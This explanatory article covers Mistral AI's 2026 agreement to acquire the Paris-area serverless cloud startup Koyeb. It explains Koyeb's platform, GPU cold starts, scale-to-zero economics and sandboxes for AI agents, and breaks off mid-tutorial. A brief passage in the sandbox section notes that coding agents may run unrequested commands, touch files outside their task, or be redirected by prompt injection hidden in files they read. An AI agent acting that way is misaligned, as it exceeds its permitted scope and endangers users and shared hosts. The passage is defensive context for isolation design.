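# Mistral AI's acquisition of the cloud startup Koyeb

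## The announcement of 17 February 2026 and the two companies

On 17 February 2026 Mistral AI, a French company that develops artificial intelligence models, announced that it had agreed to buy Koyeb, a cloud computing startup based on the edge of Paris. Cloud companies rent out computing over the internet. Koyeb's service is "serverless", meaning that a customer supplies a program and Koyeb's software finds machines to run it, starts and stops copies as demand changes, and bills for use. Mistral wanted this software, and the small team behind it, for Mistral Compute, the cloud business it had announced in June 2025.

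The deal was tiny by AI industry standards. Koyeb had at most sixteen people, and neither company disclosed the price. But it was Mistral's first acquisition, and although Mistral was known for its models, it chose a company in the business of running them.

### Mistral in early 2026

Of Mistral's three founders, Arthur Mensch and Guillaume Lample studied at École Polytechnique and Timothée Lacroix at the École Normale Supérieure, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). Slator's *Mistral Series C at 1.7bn EUR* (2025) dates the company to 2023 and describes the founders as former Meta and Google researchers. Koyeb's founders decided in talks with Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, that the two companies wanted to build the same thing.

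Mistral became known for its open-weight models. A model's weights, or parameters, are the numbers adjusted during training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The developer of an open-weight model publishes these numbers, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model without going through the developer. Reporters often call such models "open-source", as SiliconANGLE's *Mistral AI acquires AI infrastructure startup Koyeb* (2026) does. But that term implies more than published weights, and the developer of an open-weight model can keep the training data and code private.

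Open weights help explain why Mistral would want a cloud. A company that gives a model away cannot charge for access to the model alone, so it has to sell something related, such as custom work or the computing on which the model runs. That computing is done mostly on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many calculations in parallel. Developers use them for training and then for inference, which means running the finished model to produce answers. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as people use the model, and its volume rises and falls with demand. Koyeb's software manages this kind of load.

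Mistral had raised about €2.8 billion in the 27 months to September 2025. Orrick (2025), its law firm, lists a seed round of €105 million in June 2023, followed by €385 million that December, €600 million in June 2024 and €1.7 billion in September 2025. ASML (2025), the Dutch maker of chip-making equipment, put €1.3 billion into the last round. Caisse des Dépôts' *Mistral AI raises €1.7B to accelerate technological progress with AI* (2025) gives a post-money valuation of €11.7 billion, which includes the new cash, so the investors valued the business itself at €10 billion.

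The valuation was equivalent to about $13.8 billion, the figure Slator gives. Landauro's Reuters report from the day of the deal, *France's AI company Mistral buys cloud service startup Koyeb*, gives $11.7 billion. That is almost certainly the euro amount with the wrong currency sign, because €11.7 billion comes to $13.8 billion at the exchange rate printed under the story. Later in 2026, Mistral raised another €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion, as it announced in *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

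Revenue was much smaller. Techzine's *Mistral AI secures its first acquisition with Koyeb* puts it at a run rate of $400 million, with a target of $1 billion for 2026. A run rate projects the current pace of sales over a full year. Companies that rely on subscriptions and long contracts usually count only the repeating part and call it annual recurring revenue. For a company growing this fast, both measures are higher than what customers paid over the previous twelve months. The September valuation was roughly 35 times the run rate, and so an even higher multiple of the past year's sales. Mistral needed new things to sell to justify that valuation, and rented computing was one candidate. A week before the Koyeb announcement, the company had committed €1.2 billion to data centres in Sweden.

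### Koyeb before the deal

Koyeb's company page describes Yann Léger, Edouard Bonlieu and Bastien Chatelard as former executives and founding team members of the French cloud provider Scaleway who have worked in the industry since 2011. At Koyeb, Léger became chief executive, Bonlieu took charge of the product and Chatelard of the technology. Koyeb's *Master Services Agreement* (2024) gives the company's registered address as Boulogne-Billancourt, a commune on the western border of Paris, so some press reports call it "Paris-based" and others "near Paris".

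Koyeb was founded in 2019, although some later accounts give other years. In July 2020, presenting its first product, the company wrote "When we started Koyeb in 2019", and that October Koyeb (2020) put the start one year earlier. Station F's *Koyeb raises €1.4 million to build the next generation multi-cloud provider* (2020), published by the Paris startup campus whose Founders Program included the company, also gives 2019. SiliconANGLE's *French serverless platform startup Koyeb raises $7M* (2023) gives 2020, and the founders' own account of the Mistral deal seems to point to 2021: "In 2021, we set out to build the next-generation of cloud infrastructure" (Koyeb, 2026). These later years match product milestones. Koyeb first opened to outside users in 2020, and in early 2021 it began work on the platform that Mistral agreed to buy, as it explained when it launched that platform to the public.

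That first product of July 2020 was a tool for processing data. Customers chained ready-made steps together, for example to compress a batch of images and then run computer vision on them, and stored the results with whichever provider they liked. The founders had watched Scaleway's customers spread their work over several providers, for cost, reliability or features that another provider lacked, and they wanted to make this "multi-cloud" approach easy. Koyeb had a little over 100 users at the time. In November 2020, it also let customers run their own programs, either as short functions or in containers, which are standard packages containing a program and everything it needs to run (Koyeb, 2020).

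The platform Koyeb began in 2021 dropped the earlier focus on data processing. It could host almost any web application, and developers could put one online by sending its source code to a repository that Koyeb monitored. More than 10,000 developers joined the private trial. When Koyeb opened the platform to the public in May 2022, it was running about 3,000 applications, all in Paris, its only location. The founders expected to have ten locations by the end of that year, but Koyeb had only six in November 2023, according to its *We raised $7M to Simplify App Deployment with our Global Serverless Platform* (2023).

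By then Koyeb had changed its multi-cloud idea and was running its own software on bare metal, meaning physical servers used directly, without another provider's virtualization layer. In the same 2023 post, Koyeb argued that this freed it from the big cloud companies' technical choices and prices. It also wrote that the software was "cloud-agnostic" and could work with any hardware, including GPUs, which it promised for 2024.

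Chief executive Yann Léger's author page on the Koyeb blog lists the launch dates. Koyeb introduced GPUs on schedule, with a private trial in April 2024 and a public one in June. Nvidia's H100 and A100 were among the chips on offer. In December 2024 Koyeb extended its feature for completely stopping idle programs to both GPUs and ordinary processors. In February 2025 it added AI chips from Tenstorrent, a competitor of Nvidia. In November 2025 it added sandboxes, which are isolated environments where code written by an AI agent can run without endangering anything else.

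On the day of the announcement, Koyeb had been offering GPUs to the public for only twenty months and sandboxes for three. Both built on about five years of work on hosting ordinary applications. Koyeb did not start as an AI company, although its website had by then adopted the phrase "serverless infrastructure for AI".

Koyeb wrote in February 2026 that it was operating "tens of thousands of applications" on bare metal servers in 10 locations worldwide. It had reached the ten locations planned in 2022, and the number of applications had grown at least several times over from 3,000. These are the company's own figures, and they are a poor guide to the size of the business. Koyeb had long offered a free tier for hobby projects, so the count could include students' experiments as well as banks' customer service agents. The 2023 figure of 50,000 "developers and teams" has the same weakness,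 since signing up was free. Koyeb published neither its revenue nor its number of paying customers alongside these counts.

### What the companies announced

Koyeb described the deal as a definitive agreement, which is a binding contract to sell a company, signed before the sale is complete. A letter of intent, by contrast, usually leaves both sides free to withdraw. Ownership passes only at closing, once the parties have met the conditions in the contract, which can include a regulator's approval or the consent of existing shareholders. Koyeb told its customers that completion was "subject to closing conditions" and did not list them.

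SiliconANGLE wrote that Mistral "has acquired" Koyeb, while Landauro wrote that it had "agreed to buy" the company. Landauro's wording is correct for 17 February, when Koyeb still belonged to its founders and investors.

Reporters also disagree about how many people came with it. Landauro counts 16, made up of 13 employees and three co-founders. SiliconANGLE reports a 16-person team, and The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* mentions the founders "and all 13 team members". Techzine includes the three founders in the 13. The majority for 16 is weaker evidence than it looks, because all four outlets were probably working from the same press material, and a single loose phrase there would explain the disagreement. Koyeb's undated team page does not settle the question. It lists 11 people, including the founders, but omits David Lechevalier, who was still co-writing product announcements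 for the company blog in May 2025. Sixteen seems more likely. Nobody disputes that the whole team was to move.

Koyeb's staff were due to join Mistral's engineering team under Lacroix in March 2026. Koyeb said they would all work full-time on Mistral Compute and that its existing platform would keep running while gradually becoming "a core component" of Mistral's cloud.

In the statement that Landauro quotes, Mistral called the purchase a significant step in its mission "to build a full-stack AI champion". Full stack is Mistral's term for owning the models, the products made from them and the computing on which both run. Techzine guessed that more acquisitions would follow, and two did that year. In May Mistral signed a definitive agreement to acquire Emmi AI, which specialises in models of physical processes (Mistral AI, *Emmi joins Mistral to accelerate the AI-native industry*, 2026). In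 September it bought Pimento, a Paris startup that generates advertising material. *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026* (Dina, 2026) counts Pimento as the third acquisition of the year, and Koyeb was the only cloud company among the three.

Mistral named five uses for what it was buying. Koyeb had demonstrated much more in some of these areas than in others.

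The broadest aim was to build a cloud. Lacroix said in a statement quoted by Techzine that Koyeb would "contribute to building a true AI Cloud". The phrase alone commits Mistral to very little, since any company that rents out GPUs could use it. But Koyeb had a working cloud product, with billing, monitoring, networking between locations and customers who depended on it. Building all that from nothing takes years, as Koyeb's own history shows.

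Another use was support for sandboxes and MCP servers. An MCP server is a program that gives an AI model access to tools or data, such as a search of a company's files, through a shared standard called the Model Context Protocol. SiliconANGLE reports that Mistral planned to use Koyeb's technology to strengthen a sandboxing feature it already offered to users of its code-writing models. Koyeb's sandboxes were promising but had a short record, as they were still in public preview in November 2025.

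Mistral also expected help with on-premises deployment, which means installing its models on hardware that the customer owns or controls. Koyeb had the least direct experience with this use. Its business was hosting customers' software on the provider's machines, and Léger did not announce a product for customers' own data centres in any of the 48 posts on his author page. The case that Koyeb could help therefore rests on its software's flexibility. Koyeb had made the same platform work on its bare metal servers and, from 2024, in the data centres of Amazon's cloud division AWS, and it had added support for chips from different makers. Its team has probably met many of the problems of running software in a customer's server room, but not all of them. For example, a bank or a ministry may forbid outside access to its machines, so the software's developers cannot log in to repair it.

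The last two uses, getting more out of each GPU and helping Mistral's inference teams handle more work, are close to what Koyeb did every day. GPUs are expensive, and one reserved for a model nobody is querying costs its owner nearly as much as a busy one. Switching the model off frees the GPU for someone else, but the model's next user has to wait while it starts again. Koyeb had worked on that trade-off for the fourteen months before the sale, and SiliconANGLE repeats Koyeb's claim that it could wake a stopped program in under 200 milliseconds.

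## How serverless computing works for AI models

Koyeb measured those 200 milliseconds on ordinary programs running on a CPU, a computer's general-purpose processor. A large AI model on a GPU takes much longer to start, often a minute or more. The savings from serverless computing for AI depend largely on how short that wait can be.

### What counts as serverless

In serverless computing, the provider chooses the servers and decides how many copies of a program to run. *Fast Serverless LLM Cold Starts by Sharing and Prewarming Startup Work* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines the term more strictly, also requiring that the number of copies can fall to zero when nobody is using the program and that the customer pays only while copies are running.

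A rented virtual machine meets neither condition. It is a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer, and the customer chooses its size, maintains its software and pays for every hour it exists. A managed Kubernetes cluster comes closer. Kubernetes is software that spreads containers over a group of machines, and in the managed version the provider maintains Kubernetes itself. But the customer usually still pays for the machines in the group, including the idle ones.

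Functions as a service meets both conditions but is narrower than what Koyeb sells. The customer uploads a short function that runs when an event triggers it, usually with a time limit. A per-token model API hides the machines most. The customer sends text to a model that the provider already runs, and pays by the token (a word or piece of a word). This is convenient for popular models, but the customer cannot choose the hardware or run their own program.

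Koyeb sits between these last two. It is a platform as a service, meaning that it takes a customer's code or container and does everything needed to keep it running. Some such platforms charge for a fixed number of machines and so are not strictly serverless. Whether Koyeb is serverless in that sense depends on a setting that stops idle programs. Koyeb's *Scale to Zero* (2024), the launch post for this feature, describes it as optional and suggests keeping at least one copy running if users cannot tolerate a cold start, the delay before a stopped program answers its first request. A customer who does this pays around the clock, much as they would for a virtual machine.

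### From code to a running program

Koyeb accepts source code from GitHub or a folder on the developer's computer, as well as finished containers. If it receives source code, its build software detects the programming language, installs the program's dependencies and packages the result as a container image, the file from which containers start. The software reuses parts of earlier builds where it can, then stores the image in Koyeb's registry.

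The customer's order to Koyeb is a short description of the image, the memory each copy needs and the regions where it should run. According to Koyeb's 2023 engineering post *Building a global deployment platform is hard, here is why*, the platform saves this description in a database, splits it into one order per region and sends each order to Nomad, a scheduler made by the software company HashiCorp. Nomad's servers assign the work to a physical machine, and a Nomad agent on that machine starts the program. Koyeb calls each running copy an instance.

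Every region has its own Nomad cluster, while accounts, billing and the main database are in one global cluster. If a machine or a data centre fails, Nomad can restart the instances elsewhere in the same region. If the global cluster fails, customers cannot deploy anything new, but programs that are already running keep running. Koyeb's engineers once accidentally deleted the entire global cluster of their test environment, and the test regions kept working. With this design, Nomad could no longer move programs out of a region that had failed completely, so Koyeb had to handle that case itself.

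This layout also made it quicker to open new locations. The second region, Washington, took less than a month, and in the summer of 2023 Koyeb opened four more in half that time. This experience is relevant to a buyer planning new data centres, although Koyeb was installing software on servers that others had built. In 2021 Koyeb described itself as a cloud provider built on top of other cloud providers. It had decided against installing its own hardware, so the term "bare metal" does not indicate who owns a server.

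Koyeb started on Kubernetes and left it partly because it wasted memory that Koyeb could otherwise have rented to customers. The Kubernetes agent used between 10% and 25% of the memory on each host, while its replacement used about 100 megabytes.

Each instance runs inside its own lightweight virtual machine, which keeps customers' programs apart. Koyeb first created these machines with Firecracker, software from Amazon's cloud division, but Firecracker's limits on giving virtual machines direct access to hardware ruled out GPUs. According to Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* (2025), the company switched to Cloud Hypervisor. It also added a layer called Kata Containers so that it could change its virtual machine software again without rebuilding everything around it.

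A running program can't be reached until the network has its address. Koyeb's load balancers use Envoy, a widely used traffic router, and an internal service called knetwork keeps their routes up to date. Consul holds the list of running programs in each region. These updates used to be slow, but in *70% Faster Deployments and High-Performance Private Network* (2024), Koyeb reported that new services went live in between a couple of seconds and 90 seconds, down from as much as five minutes. The post jokingly excludes anyone with "a 200GB model" in their container image. Koyeb had replaced Kuma, which put a separate network program beside every instance, with Cilium, which does most of this work inside the Linux kernel.

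Koyeb's *From Envoy to Consul* (2025) reports that the wait between the end of the build and the first successful response was typically under 30 seconds by July 2025, and that a one-line change to caching code had increased it to several minutes.

The platform checks that a new instance works before sending users to it. The default check runs every 30 seconds and tests only whether the instance accepts a network connection, which a program may do well before it is ready. Koyeb's *Autoscaling* guide therefore recommends a stricter check that requires a proper reply to a web request. Koyeb's *Deployments* guide explains that during an update, the old version keeps running until the new one passes its checks. This means a customer running a model on one GPU pays for two during the changeover.

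A user's request goes to Koyeb's nearest edge location, then to the nearest region running the program, and finally to a healthy instance there. According to Koyeb's *Edge Network* guide, the platform closes the connection after 100 seconds by default. Ordinary websites respond well within that limit, but a large model that has to start first might come close to it.

### Scaling, sleeping and waking

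Autoscaling means changing the number of instances as demand changes. The customer sets a minimum, a maximum and one or more targets, such as average memory use or requests per second. If three instances are each using 80% of their memory and the target is 50%, they use 240% of one instance's memory in total, so the program needs five instances. If it is also receiving 3,000 requests per second with a target of 500 per instance, it needs six. Koyeb runs the larger number, six.

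The platform adds all the missing instances at once but removes them at roughly one per minute, so a short lull does not leave the program short of capacity. Koyeb's *The engineering behind autoscaling with HashiCorp's Nomad on a global serverless platform* (2024) explains that Nomad's autoscaler originally could not limit how many instances it removed in one step, and that Koyeb's engineers added this limit.

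The choice of scaling target matters more for AI models than for websites. Koyeb's *Serverless GPUs* lists requests per second, simultaneous connections and response time as the targets for GPU instances. Koyeb averages requests per second over five minutes but checks connections every 15 seconds. If a customer scales on requests per second and the model takes another minute to start, a sudden spike in traffic could end before the new instance is ready.

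When traffic stops completely, scale-to-zero can stop the last instance too, by default after five minutes without a request or an open connection. Customers choose between two kinds of sleep, and Koyeb's *Scale-to-Zero* guide gives a waking time for each. In Deep Sleep, Koyeb stops the instance and later creates a new virtual machine, which takes one to five seconds. In Light Sleep, it suspends the virtual machine by writing its full state to disk and later restores it in about 200 milliseconds.

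Koyeb runs a small program in each host's kernel, using a Linux feature called eBPF, to count the network packets going to every instance. If the count stops rising for long enough, a companion program called scaletozero-agent suspends the instance by saving its virtual machine to disk.

But Koyeb's own health checks also send packets, which would have kept every instance awake forever, so the engineers marked those packets to make the counter skip them. A sleeping instance also cannot answer a health check, and Nomad would restart it as broken, so the agent responds in its place that it is healthy. When a real visitor arrives, the first packet gets no reply because the instance is still waking. The visitor's computer automatically tries again, as internet connections normally do, and by then the program should be running.

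When Koyeb (2025) launched Light Sleep in August 2025, it promised wake-ups in under 200 milliseconds, but only "for CPU workloads". GPU instances had only Deep Sleep, which took one to five seconds to wake. That time covered creating the virtual machine but not loading a model. Koyeb did not make this distinction when it announced the Mistral deal in February 2026. It listed "sub-second scale-to-zero" among its capabilities, in a sentence that opened with serverless GPUs. Readers could easily take this to mean that a sleeping model would answer within a second, but Koyeb had published no measurement to support that.

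Extending fast waking to GPUs was harder than Koyeb had expected. In December 2024 the company wrote that memory snapshots would cut cold starts to a few hundred milliseconds "in a couple of weeks". The snapshots took eight months to arrive and worked only on CPUs, and Koyeb named GPU snapshots as the next step. These are difficult because a GPU has its own memory, and not all hardware allows software to save and restore it. In August 2026, six months after the deal, Light Sleep was still a preview available only for CPU instances, according to the user guide.

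Koyeb's *Changelog #100* (2025) reports that GPU instances started twice as fast, but gives no times in seconds. After the Mistral announcement, Koyeb's *Changelog #112* reported that network updates for web services and sandboxes took 30% to 50% less time in its own benchmark. Neither change makes the model itself load faster.

### Why large models start slowly

A model with 24 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (two bytes) each, takes up 48 gigabytes. The computer has to copy all of it into the GPU's memory before the model can run normally, which takes 24 seconds at 2 gigabytes per second. Koyeb gave 10 gigabits (1.25 gigabytes) per second as the top speed of its private network in 2024, and at that speed the copy would take about 38 seconds.

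The copy is much faster if the weights are already in the server's main memory. In *Breaking the Ice*, Kabakibo, Trivedi and Wang (2026) found that loading times from memory grew in direct proportion to the model's size. A model with 16 billion parameters took nearly five seconds, so one with 24 billion should take a little over seven.

To wake the same model in 200 milliseconds, a server would have to move 240 gigabytes per second. That is almost four times what the PCIe 5.0 connection between a server and an Nvidia H100 can carry in one direction. Even perfect GPU snapshots would therefore not wake a model of this size as fast as Koyeb woke web applications, unless the weights stayed on the GPU, where they would take up the memory that scale-to-zero is supposed to free.

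Loading the weights is only part of a cold start. Kim and colleagues timed vLLM, a popular open-source program for running language models, together with ServerlessLLM, a research system that speeds up loading. They started each model on a server that had never run it, with the weights on a local disk. A 7-billion-parameter model took 74.3 seconds to start.

| Stage | What happens | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
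| Process start | The front end starts and loads its software libraries | 7.5 |
| Engine start | A second process loads the same libraries again, prepares the GPU and reads the model's configuration | 17.2 |
| Model load | The weights move from disk to GPU memory | 6.9 |
| Compilation | vLLM turns the model into code tuned for the GPU | 24.4 |
| Memory profiling | A trial run shows how much GPU memory is left for users' requests | 12.6 |
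| Graph capture | vLLM records sequences of GPU operations so that it can replay them quickly | 5.7 |

The last figure is the total minus the other five stages. Across six models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, cold starts took 57 to 85 seconds, and loading the weights accounted for only 5% to 11% of that time.

*Breaking the Ice* reports a much shorter startup time of 20.3 seconds for a 3-billion-parameter model on an H100, but that figure comes from an older version of vLLM and excludes the time needed to start the container. Across nine vLLM releases, the startup time of a single model on the same type of GPU varied by more than a factor of four. Kabakibo and colleagues also found that most of the startup steps depend on the CPU, so a faster GPU would not speed them up much.

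*HydraServe* (2025), a paper on serving models in public clouds, instead treats fetching the model as the largest part of a cold start. The difference is probably because *HydraServe* deals with models whose weights the server has to fetch from remote storage, while Kim and colleagues put them on the server's own disk beforehand. A cloud with thousands of customer models cannot keep every one on every server, so it will often have to fetch them from remote storage, which is slower.

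Apart from loading, the largest model in the tests by Kim and colleagues needed between 76 and 81 seconds to start. Adding 24 seconds to load the weights of the 24-billion-parameter model gives a rough estimate of just over 100 seconds. Koyeb's default limit for a web request is 100 seconds, so the first user might get an error message instead of a slow answer. Customers can avoid this by asking Koyeb for a longer limit, by saving the results of compilation for later starts, or by skipping compilation and accepting slower answers. In its scale-to-zero guide, Koyeb suggests a simpler fix for machine learning programs that start slowly, which is to set a longer idle period, although this reduces the saving from scaling to zero.

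### Research on faster cold starts

Much of the research on this problem is about moving the weights faster. *HydraServe* splits a model across several servers, which each fetch only their own part and answer the first requests together. It also starts the container and the GPU software during the fetch. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that this design made cold starts 1.7 to 4.7 times faster. But the servers have to pass intermediate results to one another for every piece of the answer, so a split model runs less efficiently than a whole one.

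*PipeBoost* (2025) applies a similar idea within a single server. Several GPUs each load some of the model's layers and start answering requests together before any of them holds the whole model. If one GPU fails, the system reassigns its layers to the others. *λScale* (2025) sends the model from server to server over very fast network links and also starts answering requests before the transfer is complete.

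*LLMs in Cloud* reports that a system called FlashServe cut cold starts by a factor of up to 49 compared with loading from S3, Amazon's online storage. This is the largest figure in this literature, but S3 is an easy baseline to beat. The factor was 3.3 compared with ServerlessLLM, which was designed for fast loading. The survey also reports that FlashServe cut the cost of idle GPUs by 32%.

All these systems help less when loading is already a small part of the wait. In the 74-second example above, even instant loading would have left 67 seconds. Kim and colleagues therefore tried to shorten the remaining time, and noticed that servers keep repeating work that always gives the same result. For the 7-billion-parameter model, reusing 34 megabytes of compiled code saved 27 seconds, and reusing a 748-byte description of the model saved another ten.

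In their system, CAIRN, the first server to start a model puts the weights and these results into a pool of memory that other servers can read directly. Each server also keeps a half-started copy of vLLM ready, with its libraries loaded but no model chosen. Every cold start uses up one of these copies, and building a replacement from scratch took 13.9 seconds, longer than the fastest of the new cold starts. To avoid that delay, the researchers cloned replacements from a template that is always running.

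With these changes, cold starts fell from 57–85 seconds to 11–21 seconds. The median wait for the first piece of an answer fell from 32.5 to 11.8 seconds for a stream of requests modelled on real traffic. The main weakness of the result is that the team had only two servers, which emulated the shared memory pool, whereas a cloud provider would have to buy the real equipment. Even an 11-second cold start is more than fifty times Koyeb's figure for CPU programs.

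### What scaling to zero saves

Serverless computing can be cheaper than reserving a GPU when the customer needs it only part of the time. Suppose a serverless GPU costs $3 an hour, while a reserved one costs $2 an hour whether or not it is busy. The serverless GPU is cheaper only if the customer pays for less than two-thirds of the time, or 40 minutes in every hour.

Suppose a model gets six evenly spaced bursts of work an hour, each lasting two minutes. It is busy for only 12 minutes, but with a five-minute idle period the customer pays for seven minutes per burst. That adds up to 42 minutes and $2.10, slightly more than the reserved GPU. With a one-minute idle period, the customer pays for 18 minutes, or $0.90. The serverless and reserved options cost the same when the idle period is 4 minutes and 40 seconds.

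With the shorter idle period, however, users face a cold start six times an hour. If the provider also charges for the time a model spends starting, six starts of 74 seconds add more than seven minutes of billed time and raise the cost from $0.90 to about $1.27. That is still cheaper than the reserved GPU, but the saving is smaller.

Koyeb's real prices are close to the illustrative ones. The table applies the April 2026 hourly rates from Koyeb's *Pricing Calculator* to the same pattern of bursts, leaving out startup time.

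| Nvidia GPU | Price per hour | Five-minute idle period (42 minutes) | One-minute idle period (18 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L40S | $1.20 | $0.84 | $0.36 |
| A100 | $1.60 | $1.12 | $0.48 |
| H100 | $2.50 | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| H200 | $3.00 | $2.10 | $0.90 |
| B200 | $5.50 | $3.85 | $1.65 |

At 16 bits, the 24-billion-parameter model would fill the L40S's 48 gigabytes of memory and leave no room to process requests. The cheapest single GPU on the list that could run it at that precision is the A100, with 80 gigabytes.

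Koyeb (2025) announced cuts to these prices that November, from $3.30 to $2.50 an hour for the H100 and from $2.00 to $1.60 for the A100. Before the cut, a serverless H100 was cheaper than a reserved GPU at $2 an hour if it ran less than about 61% of the time. The cut raised that threshold to 80%.

The fairest comparison would be with Koyeb's own price for long-term commitments. Koyeb's *Serverless Compute* page advertised savings of up to 50% "with plans". A customer who got the full discount on an H200 would pay $1.50 an hour, and serverless would then be cheaper only if the GPU ran less than half the time.

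The right-hand column may also have been unavailable to most customers. Koyeb's guide gives five minutes as the shortest idle period for CPU instances and the default for GPUs, and the only changes it describes for paying customers make the period longer. However, the 2024 launch post said that Koyeb could customise the idle period on demand. The Pro plan also added a fixed cost of $29 a month, which included $10 of computing. The remaining $19 would buy more than six hours on an H200, so someone who used a model only a few hours a month would spend most of their money on the subscription.

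Scale-to-zero saves the most when a model is busy for a while and then idle for hours, as with an internal tool that employees use only in the morning. It saves little when requests arrive every few minutes, even if the GPU is idle most of the time.

### When the company owns the GPUs

A Koyeb customer stops paying when a model goes to sleep, but a company that owns its GPUs, as Mistral did for part of its cloud, still pays nearly as much for an idle GPU as for a busy one. The company gains only if another model or customer uses the GPU in the meantime.

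If the company runs five models, each with the same six two-minute bursts an hour, giving each model its own GPU takes five GPUs, each busy 20% of the time. The work adds up to 60 minutes an hour, so a single GPU could handle it only if no bursts overlapped and switching took no time. But the five models would need 30 starts an hour, which at 74 seconds each would take 37 minutes of GPU time. Two GPUs would then be about 80% full, and users would often wait in a queue. Three GPUs would probably handle the load comfortably, freeing two of the five. With cold starts of 11 to 21 seconds, as in CAIRN, the lost time would fall to between 5 and 11 minutes, and two GPUs might be enough.

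A company serving its own models can also use vLLM's sleep mode, which takes a model off the GPU but keeps the engine running (vLLM, 2025). It either moves the weights to the server's main memory or discards them, and both options avoid most of the 30 to 100 seconds or more that a full reload takes. Keeping five 48-gigabyte models in main memory requires 240 gigabytes, and the larger test servers that Kabakibo and colleagues used had two terabytes. A public cloud that gives every customer a separate virtual machine cannot easily swap models this way.

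A customer who pays for a GPU by the second wants a short idle period, but an owner should keep a model loaded until someone else needs the GPU, rather than remove it after five minutes. Koyeb's scheduler, load balancers and autoscaling would all be useful to an owner, but its idle timer would need different rules.

The possible gain is large because demand for AI models is uneven. Kabakibo and colleagues examined public records of real traffic and found that peak demand was 2 to 20 times the average. A company that buys enough GPUs for the peak would use 5% to 50% of them on average. Serving many customers with different busy hours would raise that share, and so would running training jobs at night. Both require additional workloads, though, and a cloud that is still looking for customers would have little to run on the GPUs that its scheduler frees.

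## Sandboxes and MCP servers: running what AI agents need

An AI agent is a program that lets a model work on a task in steps, choosing each action after seeing the result of the last. A coding agent's actions include editing files, installing software packages and running tests. The model runs on a GPU and only produces text, so the agent also needs a computer to carry out these actions, for which an ordinary CPU is usually enough.

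### Why agents need a separate place to run code

In a simple example from Mistral's *Code Interpreter* guide, a user asks for the first 20 Fibonacci numbers, and the model writes a short Python function to calculate them. Mistral's software runs the function in an isolated container and records the output, which the model uses to write its answer.

Running such code directly on a machine used for other work is risky. In a guide to running agents built with Anthropic's software, Koyeb (2025) warns that an agent might run commands nobody asked for, read or change files outside its task, or use so much computing power that too little is left for other programs. Many of these failures would be accidents, such as a loop that never ends. But an attacker can also cause them through prompt injection, which Mistral's *Security* guide describes as untrusted content meant to redirect the agent. For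 example, the attacker could hide instructions in a file the agent reads while working on something else.

On a cloud provider's servers, a program that broke out of its container might read another customer's passwords or data. Every host of web applications faces this risk, but an agent may run code that nobody has read, while most customers run code that a person wrote or at least checked.

The usual precaution is to run the code in a sandbox. Koyeb's *Overview* defines the term to cover both containers and virtual machines, so a customer can't tell from the word alone how strong the isolation is.

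### Three degrees of isolation

Ordinary containers on the same machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system that controls memory, files and devices. The kernel shows each container only its own files and processes, and can limit its memory use. Containers start quickly and add almost no overhead because they don't boot a second operating system. But every program sends its requests, known as system calls, to the shared kernel, and a single bug in how the kernel handles them can let a program escape its container.

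A stronger design puts a filter between the program and the kernel. The simplest filters block system calls that the program shouldn't need. Google's open-source gVisor goes further and handles most calls itself, so an attacker usually has to find one flaw in gVisor and another in the real kernel. Start times stay close to those of an ordinary container, but programs that make many system calls run more slowly, and some don't work at all. The slowdown matters for coding agents because installing packages and running tests can involve thousands of small file operations.

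Small virtual machines, or microVMs, offer the strongest isolation of the three. Each has its own kernel, and the processor's virtualization features separate it from the host. An attacker who takes over that kernel still has to break through the virtual machine software, which has far fewer points of attack. Each microVM needs time to boot its kernel and memory to hold it. Firecracker and similar programs keep both low by leaving out most of the hardware that a traditional virtual machine imitates.

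Google Cloud calls kernel-level isolation "non-negotiable" for agents that run code, and recommends a separate sandbox for each task. Google sells such sandboxes, but the advice makes sense for any provider whose customers share machines. A company running only its own agents on its own servers could reasonably accept weaker isolation. Koyeb already ran every customer's program in a microVM, so its sandboxes had this protection from the start.

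### Koyeb Sandboxes

Koyeb said in the November 2025 launch post for its sandboxes that customers were already running AI-generated code on its platform and writing their own tools to send commands, manage files and start background processes. Koyeb Sandboxes packaged these functions into a software library, so the new product was a fairly thin layer over the platform Koyeb had spent years building.

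A developer's program creates a sandbox by sending Koyeb a container image and a name. It can then write files, run commands, read their output and open the sandbox to outside visitors. According to Koyeb's lifecycle guide, a program that loses its connection can find the sandbox again by its identifier. When the program is finished, it can delete the sandbox and everything in it. Programs sometimes crash before doing so, and in January 2026 Koyeb added automatic deletion after a set time or a period of inactivity (*Changelog #108*, 2026).

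Sandboxes can run on CPUs or GPUs, and the lifecycle guide sets no limit on their number or duration. The launch post advertises cold starts "as low as 250ms", but Koyeb's *Serverless AI Infrastructure Going into 2026* uses that figure for waking an idle virtual machine. Koyeb promises only that a new sandbox starts "in seconds", so an agent can resume a paused task faster than it can start a new one.

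Koyeb's sandbox prices start at $0.000001 per second, so ten minutes on the smallest machine cost $0.0006. The model costs far more. InfoQ's *Mistral Adds Remote Agents and Work Mode to Le Chat* (2026) quotes a user who gives the price of Mistral Medium 3.5, which Mistral later used for its coding agents, as $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens. At those prices, an agent that read 100,000 tokens and wrote 10,000 would cost 22.5 cents. Ten minutes on a machine twenty times as expensive as Koyeb's smallest would add just over one cent. Mistral was therefore unlikely to earn much from sandboxes alone, but it needed them to sell agents that work in the cloud.

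SiliconANGLE repeated a claim by Koyeb that applications could use its sandboxes to launch "up to thousands of agents per day". In the launch post, "thousands of applications per day" appears in a list of customers' requirements, and Koyeb gives no measured capacity. Thousands per day can also be a small load. If 5,000 tasks of ten minutes each were spread evenly over a day, about 35 sandboxes would run at once. With one gigabyte of memory each, as in Koyeb's guide for Anthropic's software, they would fit on a single large server. Real demand comes in bursts and would need more capacity, but a daily total is little evidence of whether a platform can handle those bursts.

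### One coding task from start to finish

Nine days after announcing the deal, Koyeb (2026) published a tutorial that uses its sandboxes with Mistral Vibe, Mistral's coding agent. The task is to make a small web application greet visitors by name.

1. A script on the developer's computer creates a sandbox and gives it the developer's Mistral API key, the password that lets a program use Mistral's models. Vibe is already installed, because Koyeb's *Default Sandbox Image* includes it along with competing tools such as OpenAI's Codex.
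2. The script copies the application's code from GitHub into the sandbox and installs the packages it needs.
3. The script writes the developer's request to a file and starts Vibe with it.
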